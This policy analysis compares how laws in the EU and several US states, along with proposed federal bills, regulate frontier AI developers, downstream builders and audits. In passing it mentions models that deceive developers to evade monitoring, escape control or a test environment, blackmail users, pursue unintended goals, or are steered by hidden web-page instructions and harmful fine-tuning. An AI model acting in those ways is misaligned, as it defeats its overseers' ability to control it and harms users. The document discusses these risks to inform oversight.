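Goemans and colleagues would instead single out systems that are significantly more capable than the model inside them. Builders of these systems would take on some of the safety work now expected of laboratories. Goemans and colleagues consider this most important for systems designed for coding, cybersecurity or AI research.

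Under this proposal, the coding assistant could be covered and the hiring tool probably would not be, which is the reverse of their treatment under the AI Act. The builder is a sensible choice because it knows the scaffold and can change it, but it may know much less about the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore want laboratories to publish detailed model documentation and explain the purpose and limits of their tests, so the builder knows what the laboratory has already examined.

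Goemans and colleagues admit that finding the systems that qualify is challenging, and they don't offer a method. Williams and colleagues give some idea of the numbers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, had more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 and more than 18,000 by late that year. By early 2025 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of others. These figures are old, and not every customer or model represents a product on the market, but regulating systems is clearly a much bigger job than overseeing a few laboratories.

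Computing costs are probably not the main obstacle. At the roughly $3,500 per model calculated earlier for AISI's hacking suite, one round of tests on 18,000 products would cost about $63 million, which a government could pay. That total covers only hacking. The government would also need access to every product, as well as staff to run the tests and interpret the results, and it would have to repeat the work whenever a builder changed the scaffold or switched to a newer model.

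The rule would also be circular, because its main duty is testing, but nobody knows whether a system is significantly more capable than its model until someone has tested both. A builder that wants to stay outside the rule therefore has a reason not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar objection to laws triggered by a model's dangerous properties, which they say would discourage developers from investigating those properties.

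The result of such a test also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's own settings raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by about 36 points over a plain harness. If an outside company's software raised it by the same amount, the company's contribution would be about 36 points over the plain harness but nothing over OpenAI's settings. A law would have to specify the baseline, and a builder could argue for whichever one made its contribution look small.

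Lawmakers could avoid some of this by using a rougher trigger. For example, the rule could cover products sold for cybersecurity or autonomous coding that exceed a certain number of users or level of spending on computing power. A regulator could check these facts without testing the products. But the rule would exclude a small company with an unusually good scaffold while covering a large company with a mediocre product.

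### What should the law ask of downstream developers?

Williams and colleagues, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the same problem from the companies' side. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another organisation's model, for example by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. Their article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* focuses on the EU and the UK and leaves out organisations that use a model without modifying it.

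Downstream developers can increase risk without meaning to. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data sets weakened models' safety training. In another, researchers deliberately fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service to act on harmful instructions, and they got past the checks on their training data and on the model's inputs and outputs. Both studies used older models, and AI laboratories have worked on their safeguards since. The research shows that such modifications are possible, but Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm outside research settings. They suggest that it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm and that news reports rarely say whether anyone had modified the model.

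One of three options is to *regulate downstream*. A government could require some downstream developers to test their modified models for new dangerous abilities or to report incidents. This puts the duty on the company that changed the model, but that company may not have enough information about the model to find the risk. If it works through the laboratory's service, it may also not have enough access to fix the problem. Small firms would find compliance harder than large ones.

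It could instead *regulate upstream*, by requiring the laboratory to limit what customers can modify and to build in safeguards that survive modification. There are far fewer laboratories than customers to supervise, and laboratories have more money and expertise. However, they cannot predict every modification, and a regulator would have no direct power over a customer who got around the safeguards. A cautious laboratory might also forbid useful changes to protect itself.

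The remaining option is to pass *no new regulation* for downstream developers. The government would instead clarify how existing liability law applies to them, or publish voluntary guidance. This keeps the rules narrow but may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues would combine these in stages, starting with voluntary guidance for both laboratories and downstream developers. They expect that when governments regulate laboratories, the rules will need to include some duties to reduce the risks of later modification. Meanwhile, governments should monitor the downstream market and impose targeted duties there only where developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

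Regulating in this order suits the evidence better than regulating every builder immediately. It gives a regulator time to learn which modifications matter, and it begins with the companies that are easiest to find. The second step is the weak one, because there are several reasons, given in the previous section, to doubt that a laboratory can anticipate what outsiders will add. A government that follows this advice needs a way to notice when the upstream rules have failed, and voluntary guidance won't provide one.

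### The case for regulating use, and the reply

Many people would rather start from what an AI system is used for. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to decide which harm they want to prevent before they choose how to regulate. One of its examples is algorithmic pricing, in which companies use AI to charge different customers different prices for the same product. Collecting the data used to set those prices can harm people's privacy whatever model the company uses, and a threshold for training compute would not prevent that harm. A rule about pricing could apply to both a frontier model and a simple statistical program.

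Supporters of use-based regulation also argue that it protects innovation. The same model can write a poem, summarise a contract or reject a loan application, and only some of these uses need legal safeguards. If the law regulates only the sensitive uses, developers stay free to experiment with the technology.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for models, because so many more people use AI than develop it. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to jobs, banking, insurance, health care, education and similar services, or on the terms offered. Ball and Ramakrishnan say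 at least a dozen states have seen proposals with the same basic framework.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such paperwork might be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide on loans. But they object to the bill's definition of a decision, which also included the smaller choices that lead up to a final one. They imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement, so the business might have to write an impact assessment for its use of social media. An employer who used a language model to help draft the job description might have to do the same.

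The example works only for a larger employer, because by Ball and Ramakrishnan's own account HB 1709 exempted small businesses. It still shows how a loosely worded definition can cover very ordinary activities. But European lawmakers considered job advertisements worth regulating, since the AI Act's list includes systems intended to target them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also rely on a reading of the bill's text. Texas never enacted it, so nobody could measure what compliance would have cost or know whether the courts would have read it so broadly.

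They also worry that if every use needs an assessment, senior managers will probably take control of decisions about adopting new technology, and fewer employees will be free to try things out. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic benefits of general-purpose technologies come largely from their spread through the economy, and that decentralised experiments help them spread.

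Their other main argument is that some risks originate in training. A model might learn to deceive people or to pursue goals its developer didn't intend. By the time a business starts using it, the dangerous property is already in the weights, and the business has little chance of detecting it. The user may even be the victim, for example if an AI system tries to blackmail or defraud them, and their own impact assessment would not protect them. Legislators would also have to predict the important uses of a technology whose abilities keep growing.

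This is a strong argument against relying on use-based rules for the dangers of frontier AI. It has little bearing on biased hiring or unfair insurance pricing, where the harm comes from how an organisation uses the system. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use-based rules may be warranted, and they set aside narrow systems that only process insurance claims or recognise faces. They would regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI.

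### What became of Colorado's law

Colorado went further than Texas, but scaled its law back before it took effect. In 2024 it passed what supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. The law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge continued, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

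On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider concern about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement that month to delay its own rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

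The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* still defines its scope by use, covering technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" decisions in seven areas, including jobs, housing, lending and health care. The software company in the hiring example would have to tell employers what its tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is unreliable. An employer would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant could then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

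The new law avoids much of the trouble that Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in HB 1709. It excludes advertising, as well as tools that people use only to draft or summarise material for human review of administrative work. It also excludes general-purpose chatbots if their terms of use forbid consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions. A laboratory can therefore stay outside the law by writing suitable terms. The law probably does cover an employer who sets up the same chatbot to rank applicants, because the exclusion no longer applies once someone intends that use.

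Colorado gained this clarity by weakening the law's protections. The old law required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while the new one mainly requires them to give notice, explain decisions and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A rejected job applicant will find it easier to learn that an automated system was used in the decision, but the employer no longer has to assess each year whether the system is fair.

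## Why regulate the company instead of its models?

Far fewer companies train frontier models than build products on them. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. They argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to these companies because of their size and activities, regardless of which models they have.

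Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is and which properties of a model would be a warning sign. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main job of a frontier AI law, at least for now, is to help the government and the public find out. A law triggered by a property of a model has to settle in advance which property matters, and the answer may soon be out of date. The list of leading companies changes more slowly. Ball had already made this point in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), which calls the corporate entity a concept "unlikely to go out of fashion so rapidly". Some of the danger also comes from what a company does apart from any one model, so a law about models would miss it wherever legislators set the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules about models and uses, but in a smaller role.

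### Which risks do rules for models miss?

The clearest example is theft. Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that makes its models far more powerful. The method might be only a few pages of code, which no law would count as a model. If the laboratory guards it badly, a foreign government could steal it and train powerful models. An employee could also sabotage the company's internal safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish the procedures meant to prevent such failures. Legislators could try to regulate dangerous algorithms directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a legal description of what makes an algorithm dangerous might reveal the secret.

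They also describe systems in which dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel on parts of one task. Regulators can learn very little about such a system from its training compute. If a developer trains a small model with 10^25 FLOP and runs a hundred copies of it, the training total is still 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue only that the law shouldn't assume a hundred small models are less dangerous than one large one. They don't show that the small models are as dangerous. Their argument is reasonable, though the evidence described earlier suggests that the quality of the base model still matters a great deal.

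A company can also create a risk by combining things that are fairly safe on their own. In one example, a developer's best model is a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous unpublished biology, while a weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. Testing either model alone might reveal nothing alarming, even though the two together could be dangerous. In another example, a developer uses a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets, where the risk also depends on the company's staff, trading strategy and other software.

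These examples all support giving companies wider duties, but most of them don't require changing what brings a company under the law. A law could apply to anyone who trains a model with 10^26 operations, and then require that company to guard its secrets, vet its staff and examine how its models interact. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say it could be a sensible step towards the law they want. The example of small models is the exception, because a developer that used only small models might never cross a compute threshold.

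### Are AI developers more like banks or drug makers?

American law regulates banks largely as organisations, with requirements that depend on features such as size, but it regulates medicines mainly one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan's explanation is that a pill does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. The process of developing drugs also changes little from year to year, while financial products change quickly. They think AI developers are more like banks in both respects.

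For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the comparison is a good one. The developer can loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some requests to a different model without changing the weights that a regulator might have tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "configuration drift" and gives it as a reason to keep checking after release. Attackers also keep finding new ways around safeguards, for example by hiding instructions in web pages that an agent will read. And if a developer uses a model with a hidden flaw to train its next models or to watch for intruders, the new models or the company's security may fail too.

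The comparison works less well for a model that anyone can download. Its developer can't repair or withdraw the copies, which makes it more like a pill, except that users can retrain it. Drug and financial regulation also differ less than the argument suggests. Drug regulators inspect factories as well as approving products, because a badly run factory can contaminate a good medicine. Finance has rules for particular products too, such as the consumer protection laws that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention in a note.

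A bigger difference is that a bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with its loans and demand more capital, while nobody has a comparable figure for the safety of an AI developer. The comparison with banks is therefore a good reason to supervise AI developers continuously, but supervisors would still have to work out what to look for.

### The billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The term means work to develop or train models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim that the models perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least as well as a typical person.

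The figure is only an illustration. Legislators could choose a different amount, or count only spending on computing power. A company that spent $600 million on computing power and $500 million on staff and other research costs would be above the line on total spending, but well below it on computing power alone. A law could also cover companies that meet either test, or only those that meet both. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a mixed option, in which the law would cover any company that had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, or at a computing cost of $100 million. The law's duties would then apply to all the company's risky activities.

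Legislators without technical training can understand a spending test, start-ups fall outside it, and the government can concentrate its few experts on a handful of firms. But spending, too, can be hard to count. A data centre may train models one day and serve customers the next, and the same engineers may work on a general-purpose model and an advertising tool. The company would have to divide these costs and could do so in its own favour, although accountants have long experience with such disputes. The sample definition also depends partly on a company's aims, which the company could dispute.

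The test could also miss a laboratory that learned to match the leaders for $300 million a year, just as a compute threshold can miss an efficient model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect their trigger to need updating less often than a model-based one, because companies' spending changes more slowly than their models. That is plausible, but if spending on AI kept rising, a fixed sum would cover more and more ordinary companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, describes thresholds as often "imperfect but necessary". It recommends that lawmakers make it possible to replace the measure itself as well as update the number.

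### How can a law avoid defining a "new model"?

Under a model-based law, a developer would have to disclose risks and precautions when it releases a new model. But developers often make new products by fine-tuning or combining models they already have, or by adding software to them. If every small change counts as a new model, developers have to file reports constantly, but if only a complete retraining counts, a large jump in ability from better software could go unreported.

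Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require laboratories to report at regular intervals. Each report would state whether the laboratory has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it is training, storing or deploying, and would describe its tests and precautions. Suppose a laboratory that reports every six months rewrites the scaffold of its coding agent, and the agent starts breaking into test networks it previously could not breach. The laboratory would include this in its next report, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent is a new model. Between reports, the laboratory would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm.

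They apply the same idea to model specs, documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave. The law could require an up-to-date spec for everything the company offers to the public, and let the company choose whether to write one document or several.

This avoids one argument about definitions but leaves others, because someone still has to decide when a capability is "major" or a gain "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this, but say these difficulties come from the subject and would exist under any law. A company could no longer stay outside the law by failing to look for danger, but it could still run weak tests and truthfully report that it found nothing. The description of the tests therefore matters as much as the results.

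### What duties could a company have?

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without recommending any, partly because they may disagree with each other about them. Under the lightest rules, companies would disclose their riskiest activities, such as training, safety testing and the in-house use of powerful models. A stricter law could require a plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for especially dangerous decisions. Their strictest example is nuclear power. American plants need a licence for each site, and government inspectors check them continuously. Staff need security clearances, and operators go through intensive formal training.

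A government can move along this range over time. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which also recommends a regime focused on companies, suggests starting with broad principles, such as that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would watch closely how each company met these principles, and some might have permanent desks in the developers' offices. They would write more detailed rules as they learned what worked.

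This approach needs regulators who know enough to judge a company's choices. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that governments have few such people. Close daily contact with companies also increases the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball called it crucial to work out how a law could single out companies without inviting capture.

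### Could a company split itself up?

A company that spends $1.6 billion a year might split itself into two subsidiaries that spend $800 million each, and claim that neither is above the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this kind of trick. Under a doctrine called *veil piercing*, a court can ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners. Bankruptcy courts can sometimes pool the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat several firms as one employer, and banking law looks at who controls a company. They add that with so few developers at the frontier, an attempt to evade the law would be obvious.

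The doctrines that depend on judges may be weaker than this suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), in which a New York man was accused of splitting a taxi fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. The court found that the complaint, as it stood, did not justify making him personally liable. They also cite *Owens Corning* (2005), in which an appeal court refused to pool the assets of a group of companies. A legislature would do better to write a statute that adds together the spending of all companies under common control. California already counts affiliates' revenue this way. But two independent companies that shared the cost of their research would still count separately, unless the law also covered joint projects.

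### Small firms and established ones

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to firms that spend far less than $1 billion. As costs fall, models well behind the frontier might help many people make biological weapons. They concede that they don't have "any very good answer" for how to regulate such models. A separate company-based law could cover the smaller firms making these models if there were a manageable number of them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence. They maintain that the leading companies would still need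 special supervision, because the most advanced systems would pose their own risks.

Goemans and colleagues worry that licences and entry requirements can favour established companies over new ones. A high spending threshold solves this for start-ups by exempting them from all duties. It helps less when a challenger grows past the threshold, especially if the challenger then has to wait for a licence that its rivals already hold. An audit would be a minor expense for a company of that size. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the simplest kind would cost $300,000 to $600,000, at most 0.06% of $1 billion.

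Goemans and colleagues also warn that companies may comply with rules for organisations only on paper. A company might set up the required committees and write the required plans without changing how it makes decisions. Such rules are especially prone to this because much of the evidence is written by the company itself. An outside auditor could compare those documents with what people actually do, but would need a great deal of access.

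### What would an auditor need to see?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described how such audits might work. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many authors, though it states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Several other authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain business if audits became standard.

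Their main argument is that an audit can be right about what it examined and still give a false picture of the company. Auditors might approve the public chatbot while a research model with fewer safeguards runs in-house. They might test the parts of an agent separately and miss what the parts can do together. Or they might find the public service secure while the company stores the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors had approved.

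Auditors would therefore need several versions of each important model, including some with minimal safeguards, to find out what could happen if the safeguards failed. They would need records of how the company uses its computing power, because a gap in the records could be the only sign of an undisclosed training run. To learn how the company makes decisions, they would read board minutes, incident reports and release checklists, and trace what happened after someone raised a concern. They would also interview staff in different departments and compare their answers with the written policies.

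How much of this an auditor sees determines how much an audit can prove. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents and the company's own statements | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
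| 2 | Several months or more | Repeats of some company tests, decision records, and interviews across departments | Hidden training runs, and problems in areas the auditors didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, staff and records, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

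They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, only level 1 was achievable, and they expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon.

A level 1 audit wouldn't cover most of the risks that led Ball and Ramakrishnan to focus on companies. It examines one system, so it would probably miss a badly guarded algorithm or a dangerous combination of two other models. A level 2 audit could reveal that a company had stopped following a safety procedure, if the auditors happened to examine that part of the business. But level 2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Only a level 3 audit could give much confidence that nobody was hiding a major training run.

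Auditors' dependence on fees from the companies they audit could also compromise the result. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of the risk when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Frontier AI auditors would find it hard to stay below this limit, because an auditor with five equal clients and no other business would get 20% of its income from each. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay instead, but Brundage and colleagues find too little evidence to recommend any one of these. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and a separate body to inspect the auditors' work. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full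 time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, so qualified auditors would be scarce at first.

Auditors also need a standard to judge the company against. Current laws generally require a developer to have safety policies, but say little about what the policies must achieve. A company that promised only to think about safety before each release could easily pass an audit of its promises. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply the industry's best practices as well as the law and the company's own policies. No set of criteria is yet both generally accepted and detailed enough. Writing one will be difficult because rigid criteria would encourage the box-ticking that audits are supposed to prevent, while loose ones would let companies shop around for a lenient auditor.

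## How do existing frontier AI laws regulate companies?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois combine a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserve the strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. No American law yet regulates an AI developer for its size alone.

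California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature had already approved a similar measure, the RAISE Act, when SB 53 passed (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026, and it now shares SB 53's definitions and thresholds. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of the best models will offer them in those states anyway.

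Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced a revised version of its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### The state laws and federal proposals compared

All five texts require developers to publish a *transparency report* when they release a frontier model. They also require larger developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which is their plan for managing catastrophic risk. The differences listed in the table are taken mainly from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), Morrison Foerster and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

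| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic trigger | Model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same, plus revenue above $50 million | Model above 10^26 operations |
| Trigger for stricter duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Close to the states' test | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months |
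| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | Every six months | Every year, with further assessments for the very largest |
| Ownership filing | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
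| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | Federal and state attorneys general | US attorney general, and state ones that opt in |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | Never enacted | Not enacted |

The FRONTIER Act has a third tier for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Of the five texts, the Act comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating companies by what they spend. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, made the familiar argument in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that this spares smaller innovators from federal red tape. But spending only affects how many duties a company has once it has crossed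 the compute threshold, so a company that spent $20 billion on small models would have no duties.

The bill's $1 billion threshold is also easier to reach than Ball and Ramakrishnan's. They proposed $1 billion in a single calendar year, whereas a company meets the bill's threshold by spending an average of about $333 million a year for three years. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. A separate draft statute by Ball follows standard accounting rules and counts only costs mainly attributable to frontier AI research and development.

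A new Commerce Department official could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

### Four companies, three tests

Four invented companies show how much depends on the choice of trigger. Assume each company's revenue and spending have stayed constant for three years.

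- **The large developer** has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It earns $8 billion a year and spends $6 billion on AI research and development.
- **The start-up** has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It earns $10 million a year and spends $250 million.
- **The agent builder** earns $30 billion a year and spends $2 billion on software agents, all of which run on another company's model.
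- **The research lab** spends $1.5 billion a year, sells nothing, and has never trained a model with more than 6 × 10^25 operations.

| Company | SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | All duties | Covered | Top tier |
| Start-up | Basic duties only | Not covered | Basic duties only |
| Agent builder | None | Probably not covered | None |
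| Research lab | None | Covered | None |

Under California's basic duties, the start-up would have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but it would not need a framework. The $1 billion test would not cover it, although its model used more than a third as much training compute as the market leader's. If the agent builder bought the start-up, their combined revenue would exceed $500 million, and every duty in SB 53 would apply the following year.

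The agent builder is the difficult case for supporters of entity regulation. It is richer than the large developer and may be selling the more dangerous product, but SB 53 doesn't apply to it because it has trained no frontier model. A spending test using Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording wouldn't cover it either, because that wording counts only work to develop or train broadly capable models, and a scaffold is not a model. To cover this company, a legislature would have to count spending on agents and other systems as well.

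Fine-tuning makes the agent builder's position less certain, because the American definitions count it together with the original training run. If the agent builder fine-tunes a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a regulator could argue that the result is a new frontier model and that the agent builder is its developer. The agent builder would answer that it did only a tiny share of the training. The European Commission addressed this problem with its one-third rule, but the American definitions have no equivalent.

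The research lab shows the weakness of revenue tests. If it doubled its largest training run to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it would become a frontier developer under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but it would still have only the basic duties because it has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a large developer only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so spending $4.5 billion over three years would make no difference. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford compliance, but investors can fund a lot of research before a company sells anything.

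### What counts as an incident?

The state laws define a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

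An exception covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. This could matter for agents. If a scaffold and specialised hacking tools carry out most of an attack, the developer can argue that its model contributed little. The argument would probably fail for a system like the coding assistant, whose scaffold would be useless without a capable model.

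The companies must also report *critical safety incidents*, which the states define narrowly. Under the Illinois definition, theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a large developer's best model, the company would not have to report this as an incident until somebody was hurt, by which time the state could do little about it. The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury requirement for both.

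A model can also trigger a report without injuring anyone if it deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The June federal draft left deception out of its definition, as Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, but the July bill put it back. Representative Erin Houchin, another co-sponsor of the bill, said an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment was the kind of incident that shouldn't be kept secret.

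### Models that never leave the company

*Internal deployment* means using a model inside the company that made it, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Staff might use the model to write code, run experiments or help design its successor. A rule that applies only from release would not cover these uses.

The state laws avoid part of this problem because they apply once a company starts training a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers any company that has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so a company cannot avoid the law by keeping its model secret. However, some of the duties depend on whether the model is released, and others depend on the company's revenue.

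Suppose the large developer finishes a new model in January and uses it in-house until October, when it puts the model on sale. Its framework must already explain how it manages the risks of internal use. In Illinois, once the framework duty begins in 2028, the framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house. The developer would also have to send California and Illinois quarterly summaries of any assessments of these risks, perhaps three by October. But it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report on the model until October, nine months after employees started using it.

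The start-up and the research lab would not have to send these summaries. If the lab trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and never released it, it would have to report any critical safety incident, as narrowly defined above, and little else. This is a serious gap, because a well-funded lab that does not release its models has no customers who might notice a problem, yet it has to disclose less than a company selling a chatbot.

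The FRONTIER Act also defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, so internal use alone would not require a public report. But it would go further for the very largest developers, which would have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, a private body that assesses whether a developer's precautions are adequate. These assessments would cover internal use as well as released models.

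*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would define deployment to include internal use. The group says there is already evidence that models can become dangerously capable inside a company before public release. It also wants developers to tell the government every quarter how far they have automated their own AI research, and to report major changes within four business days. Politico reported that Trahan's revised bill would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

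### What happens to a company that breaks the law?

A company can break these laws by failing to publish or report required information, by making a false statement, or by failing to follow its own safety framework. Making the last of these a violation matters most, because it lets an attorney general enforce safety promises that companies could once abandon at will.

The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the stricter duties can cover. The large developer in the example earns $1 million in a little over an hour. Illinois also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current ownership filing. The penalty for breaking this licence-like rule is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees the company owes.

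The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the June draft's penalties may be less strict than the states', because the state laws don't clearly limit penalties for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. That could be true if a state can prove several violations on the same day, but the federal approach looks much harsher for a single continuing violation. Under the draft, a company that went 90 days without publishing a required framework could owe $90 million.

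Prosecutors also have to find out about a breach. They can compare published documents, but much of the evidence stays inside the company, so whistleblowers matter. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report dangers, and require large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who spots a problem may not qualify. New York's law has no whistleblower protections. The June federal draft had them, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists none in the FRONTIER Act.

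Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well these laws work. Companies may redact their published reports to protect trade secrets or security. Illinois will publish yearly summaries of the incidents its agency has reviewed, but only from January 2029, and without naming the companies. The Illinois law also gives members of the public no right to sue.

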